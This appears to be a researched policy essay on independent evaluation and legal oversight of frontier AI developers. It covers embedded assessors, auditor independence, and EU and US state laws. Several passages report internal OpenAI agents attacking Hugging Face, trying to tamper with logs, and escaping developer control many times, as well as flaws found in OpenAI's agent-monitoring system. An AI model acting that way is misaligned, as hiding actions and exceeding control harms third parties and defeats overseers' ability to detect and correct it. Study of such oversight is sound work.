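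The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI gave the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. If all three had worked eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds per message. So they left much of the reading to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

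The records were not fully reliable either. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a company's summary of the report, notes that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so an investigator who trusted every transcript could get the story wrong. The basic facts of the attack seem secure, but the account of the motive is an interpretation, and METR wrote only that the attack "seemed" to have this motive.

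METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, including how the agents' motives arose from their training. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

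| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether staff could tell | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Chooses its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, and what they miss | Six weeks from early December, no payment |
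| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

These projects are useful but narrow in scope. Transluce, for instance, can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, so it has a fair chance of noticing if OpenAI's tests for deception miss obvious cases. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is smaller. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

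Publication rights are also limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and that it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap is large because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal. If Transluce made a comparable discovery, it could report it to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report, but it could not tell the public.

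Apollo faces a different restriction. It can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that colleagues repeated a safety test until the model passed. Apollo could look for the failed attempts in the records. If it had no access to those records and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, since the engineer might be wrong, but this one lets OpenAI block publication of its own employee's account whenever Apollo can't verify it independently.

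Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. Such explanations at least let readers tell whether evaluators found nothing or were unable to look.

The restrictions on contact with staff drew the most criticism. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that employees help evaluators find what they are missing.

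An employee who knows about a problem may not be on the list, and may not want managers to know about the conversation. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in a collaboration with outsiders. The three had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, and they say the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They are hardly neutral. Their dismissal, whatever the reason for it, could make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors.

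OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor. That is a good reason for confidentiality agreements and computers that never leave the building, but a weaker reason for the company to know which employees have raised a concern.

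The timing of publication is also disputed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it. But if assessors find that managers ignored a test result, there is no security hole to fix, and a delay mostly protects the company's reputation.

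### How Anthropic's programme compares

Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement a month earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

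METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require METR to remove only narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what it removed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, adds that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

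The comparison is a little too favorable to Anthropic, because METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle tier of evaluators who could publish without approval but would see less than METR. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

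Still, Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has similar secrets to protect, so its agreement with METR is good evidence that a company can give outsiders broad access to staff and internal systems if it wants to. The published reports are the only way to tell whether the access leads to better findings.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. But a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

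### Who pays the auditors, and who are they?

An evaluator who depends on a company for money may hesitate to criticise it. METR and Redwood took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, though they used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The credits alone fall within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit, so their estimates may be too low for investigations that use AI agents heavily.

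Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, because an evaluator also needs access, and a company can decline to renew it after an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about auditors who hope to be hired again, even when their fee doesn't depend on the result.

There is good evidence from another industry that an auditor's independence matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which they randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the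 factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the payment alone. Pollution readings are also much easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI company's safety.

AI developers could pay into a similar fund, but the fund would need enough qualified auditors to choose from. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for five AI developers and earned the same from each would get 20% of its fees from each. To stay below 10%, it would need at least eleven clients paying equal fees, and there may not be that many frontier developers. The auditor could also take other kinds of work, though consulting for the same companies would create a new conflict of interest.

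Independent experts are also scarce, because many have worked for the leading companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do specific technical tasks within an audit, while someone without shares in the company leads it. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. But a strict ban on anyone with ties to the industry could leave too few people who know what to examine.

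It can also be hard to tell an auditor from a supplier. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's project resembles contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may still help make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an audit of OpenAI.

METR is now assessing both OpenAI and Anthropic. This lets it compare the two companies, but if its methods overlook a kind of problem, both assessments will probably miss it. AI agents could help the few available experts do more, but they would introduce the errors that Greenblatt described. If those agents run on the audited company's models, they may overlook the same things as the models they are checking.

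### Do companies act on the findings?

An evaluator can find a danger without the company changing anything in response. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public evidence of how companies reacted to outside evaluations. It collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Most of this period came before the new embedded programmes.

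The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers picked out 211 that identified a model or developer and described a possible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. A new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access could count. They found no such response for 154 findings (86.0%).

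Companies may have dealt with the other 86% of findings without leaving public evidence. A company may have fixed a problem quietly because a public description would help attackers, or fixed it in the next model without mentioning the evaluator. It may also have rejected the finding for good reasons. The true share of findings that led to action could be anywhere from 14% to 100%, depending on whether companies acted on the other 25 as they claimed. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that public evidence of consistent responses is limited.

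A public response doesn't prove that a problem is gone, either. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and their access clearly helped them find several weaknesses. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

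The researchers could document that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 findings, and just one case involved binding action.

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs. A simple version would give a company 60 days to answer each serious finding by describing a fix, explaining why it disagrees, or setting a date for a decision. The evaluator would then retest any repaired system and publish whether it passed, withholding technical details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then distinguish a company that fixes problems quietly from one that does nothing.

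## Do laws ask for scores or for processes?

Casper and colleagues found just one case in which policymakers took binding action on an outside evaluation. But since 2024 the EU and three US states have passed laws about the most capable AI models, and authorities can fine companies that break them. Each law uses a number to define which developers it covers, then requires those developers to assess risks, write down how they do so and report what goes wrong. None sets a test score that a model must reach before release.

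| Law | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold for the main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million a year | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
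| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | 72 hours | First duties in January 2027, most in January 2028 |

The three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

### The number that decides who is covered

The thresholds refer to *training compute*, the number of arithmetical operations a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate is

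operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above the EU's threshold but below the American one. With the same text, a model would need about 1.1 trillion weights to reach 10²⁶.

Compute has practical advantages over a benchmark score for this purpose. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on a harness or a scoring rule. A very large training run is also hard to hide completely. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 chips 29 days.

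But compute is only a proxy for a model's ability, and an even less reliable one for how dangerous it is. A developer with better methods may build a dangerous model below the threshold. The EU Act partly deals with this by letting the European Commission add models to the list on other grounds, including benchmark results and number of users. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model is an exception. Benchmarks can therefore affect whether the EU's strictest rules apply to a model, but no score shows that the model meets those rules.

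The American laws, SB 53 and RAISE, exempt companies below a revenue threshold from most of their requirements. For example, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but earns $400 million a year must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. It doesn't need a safety framework, and the fines in both laws apply only to large developers. This gap is strange, because a developer's lower revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous.

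CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, notes that small disagreements over such definitions have often held up legislation. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify which companies are covered.

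### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses *systemic risk*, meaning that it could do harm large enough to affect the whole EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

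The Code requires a company to have a safety framework that covers at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For these, the company must define measurable levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and explain why it would accept the risk at a given level. It must also state what it will do if the risk is too high, when it will run tests during development, and who is responsible for each part of the work. Before releasing a model, it sends the EU's AI Office a report that applies the framework to that model. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

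The Code even covers safety culture. Its signs of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use. Most outside graders can't see this kind of evidence.

The Commission may demand internal documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. A company breaks the law if it fails in its duties under the Act, withholds documents or refuses access. A signatory that breaks a promise in the Code does not commit a separate offence, but it can no longer rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but those rules are a separate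 part of the Act.

### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the first of the American laws. The law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten topics, including setting danger thresholds, using outside assessors, deciding on releases and managing the risks of models they use only internally. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version noted that the bill set no particular standards for these plans, and the final law doesn't either.

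SB 53 instead makes a company's own promises enforceable. Suppose a company promises in its framework that it will not release a model that scores above 40% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until outside testers have checked the safeguards. If a model scores 45% and the company releases it without the check, it has broken its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. If the company had written only that it "may" bring in outside testers, the same release would probably have been legal.

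The law therefore uses scores, but the company chooses the test and the threshold. This also gives its lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will", and Stelling and colleagues took off points for "may". A company can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. That is still an improvement on 2025, when Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

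Some breaches are easy to prove. Anyone can check whether a company has put its framework online and whether it published the required report on a new model by the day the model was released. The state's Office of Emergency Services can check whether it received the summaries of risks from internal use, normally due every three months. It is much harder to prove that a company failed to review its safeguards before a launch, or made a misleading statement about them. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

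The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. A *critical safety incident* is one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights or alters them, and this results in death or injury,
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm,
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury,
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

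A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so only the last item seems likely to apply. The agents tried to tamper with logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but their test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover the tampering. Lawyers could still argue about whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, whereas a near-miss at a refinery would be much easier to classify.

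### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses most of the same definitions. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one, much closer to California's, in March 2026. The official code, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives the effective date as 1 January 2027.

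The final text from the New York State Senate is stricter than SB 53 in a few places. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics, and must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The text otherwise penalizes the same breaches as California's law: missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own framework.

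New York also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contact people, so a developer could meet this licence-like requirement even if its model were very dangerous.

New York is setting up an office to do the checking, and large developers pay for it. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the office will work with a research centre at Binghamton University, which will help review frameworks and run its own tests of advanced systems. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that companies can already register and that on 17 November the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI law.

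Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies do. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls it the first law in the country to require annual independent audits. From 2028 a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency will get the full report and the public a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). In 2027 the state can check only companies' annual disclosure statements and whether they make false statements about catastrophic risk or their own compliance. Failing to publish a framework, report an incident or commission an audit becomes a breach in January 2028.

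TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. The objection is fair when a company's framework is vague, because an auditor checking a promise of "adequate" safeguards has to decide what is adequate. But the company can avoid most of this by making more definite commitments. The more serious weakness is that an auditor who checks compliance with a framework may have to pass a company that promised very little and kept its word.

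### Why legislators chose this form

The best technical argument for process duties is that there is no agreed test that shows a model is safe. If a statute set a pass mark on a benchmark such as HarmBench, developers could train their models to pass without making them safer, an example of Goodhart's law. The statute would also become outdated quickly, because benchmarks need replacing more often than legislatures usually act.

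*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California's approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned. It summed up its principles as "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions but requires them to show what they have done.

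Politics also shaped SB 53. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that Meta and OpenAI had opposed (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). SB 1047 had originally included outside audits, which SB 53 left out (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 as well. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, the last changes included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropping whistleblower protection for contractors, and limiting several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

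The lack of a good safety test explains why SB 53 contains no pass mark, but it doesn't explain the small fines or the missing audits. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, criticized even the light version because it would make developers spend time on "hypothetical risks" instead of actual harms.

### Do process duties just reward paperwork?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to verify that companies comply, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A company could publish a good framework and ignore it with little to fear, as companies could in the early years of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

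Critics who prefer measurable limits can point to the laws themselves. If a company reports an incident on day 16 instead of day 15, the dates are enough to prove the breach, but to prove that it reviewed its safeguards carelessly, the state needs internal records and probably a witness. Courts and companies can also predict how a numerical limit will apply, so the outcome depends less on how persuasive a lawyer is.

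This is a good argument for some numerical requirements, but a weaker one for a safety score. A regulator could require a company to be able to stop all copies of a model within a minute, and test this with a surprise drill, or it could set a deadline for fixing known weaknesses in safeguards. Both requirements are closely tied to the hazard, and a company that worked hard to meet them would probably be safer, whereas working hard to raise a refusal score might not make it safer.

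How strongly a law deters violations also depends on the fine and the chance of being caught. Suppose a company with revenue of $10 billion gains $50 million by skipping an outside test that its framework promised, and has a one in five chance of being caught. The expected fine for a single violation of SB 53 is at most $200,000. If the same conduct broke the EU Act and drew the maximum fine of 3% of revenue, or $300 million, the expected cost would be $60 million, and skipping the test would lose money. A numerical limit with California's fines would still be cheap to break, apart from the damage to the company's reputation. Illinois' audits should raise the chance of discovery, which would help even if the fines stayed low.

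### The first year of SB 53

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) reviews how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law as a way out of a dilemma, since acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later. The report notes that some previously hypothetical risks were documented in the law's first year, such as models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

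The report considers SB 53 a critical first step, but much of what the report asks for belongs to the "verify" half. California still needs more people who can evaluate models, and it has to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. It also has to decide how detailed frameworks must be and which incident reports need attention first. These are large gaps for a law that depends on checking what companies claim. The report's contributors know the subject well, but they aren't all outsiders. Some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.

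The state will publish its first annual summary of incidents in 2027. Researchers probably won't be able to use it to test whether company grades predict incidents, because the law requires the summary to be anonymous and aggregated. It will also leave out most minor near-misses.

In 2026 Newsom also signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The register can exclude auditors with obvious conflicts of interest, but it can't increase the number of qualified auditors. The article describes rules for audits and auditors, not a requirement like Illinois's that each developer be audited every year, although its headline refers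 to required audits.

At the federal level, developers have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). These are process and governance measures, and again there is no score. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). His executive order of December 2025 had discouraged states from regulating AI, but New York and Illinois still completed their laws.

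### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegation that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. In a statement, Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety.

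Bonta also called the attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 separate cyberattacks, and a company that kept worse records might have reported fewer incidents.

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

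The suit makes two claims, unfair competition (which covers unlawful or misleading business practices) and public nuisance. Both rest on general laws much older than SB 53. The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though the court could count misleading statements to customers separately and reach a much larger sum. The state's more important requests are for a court order to change how OpenAI works and for any profits from the alleged misconduct.

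Bonta's remark about culture will be the hardest to prove, but he may win without proving it. A court can compare what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with what it did. A lawsuit can also produce better evidence of culture than those who grade companies have had. The state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and its managers to testify under oath. If engineers warned that the test environment was unsafe, this evidence could show who received the warning and why the tests went ahead.
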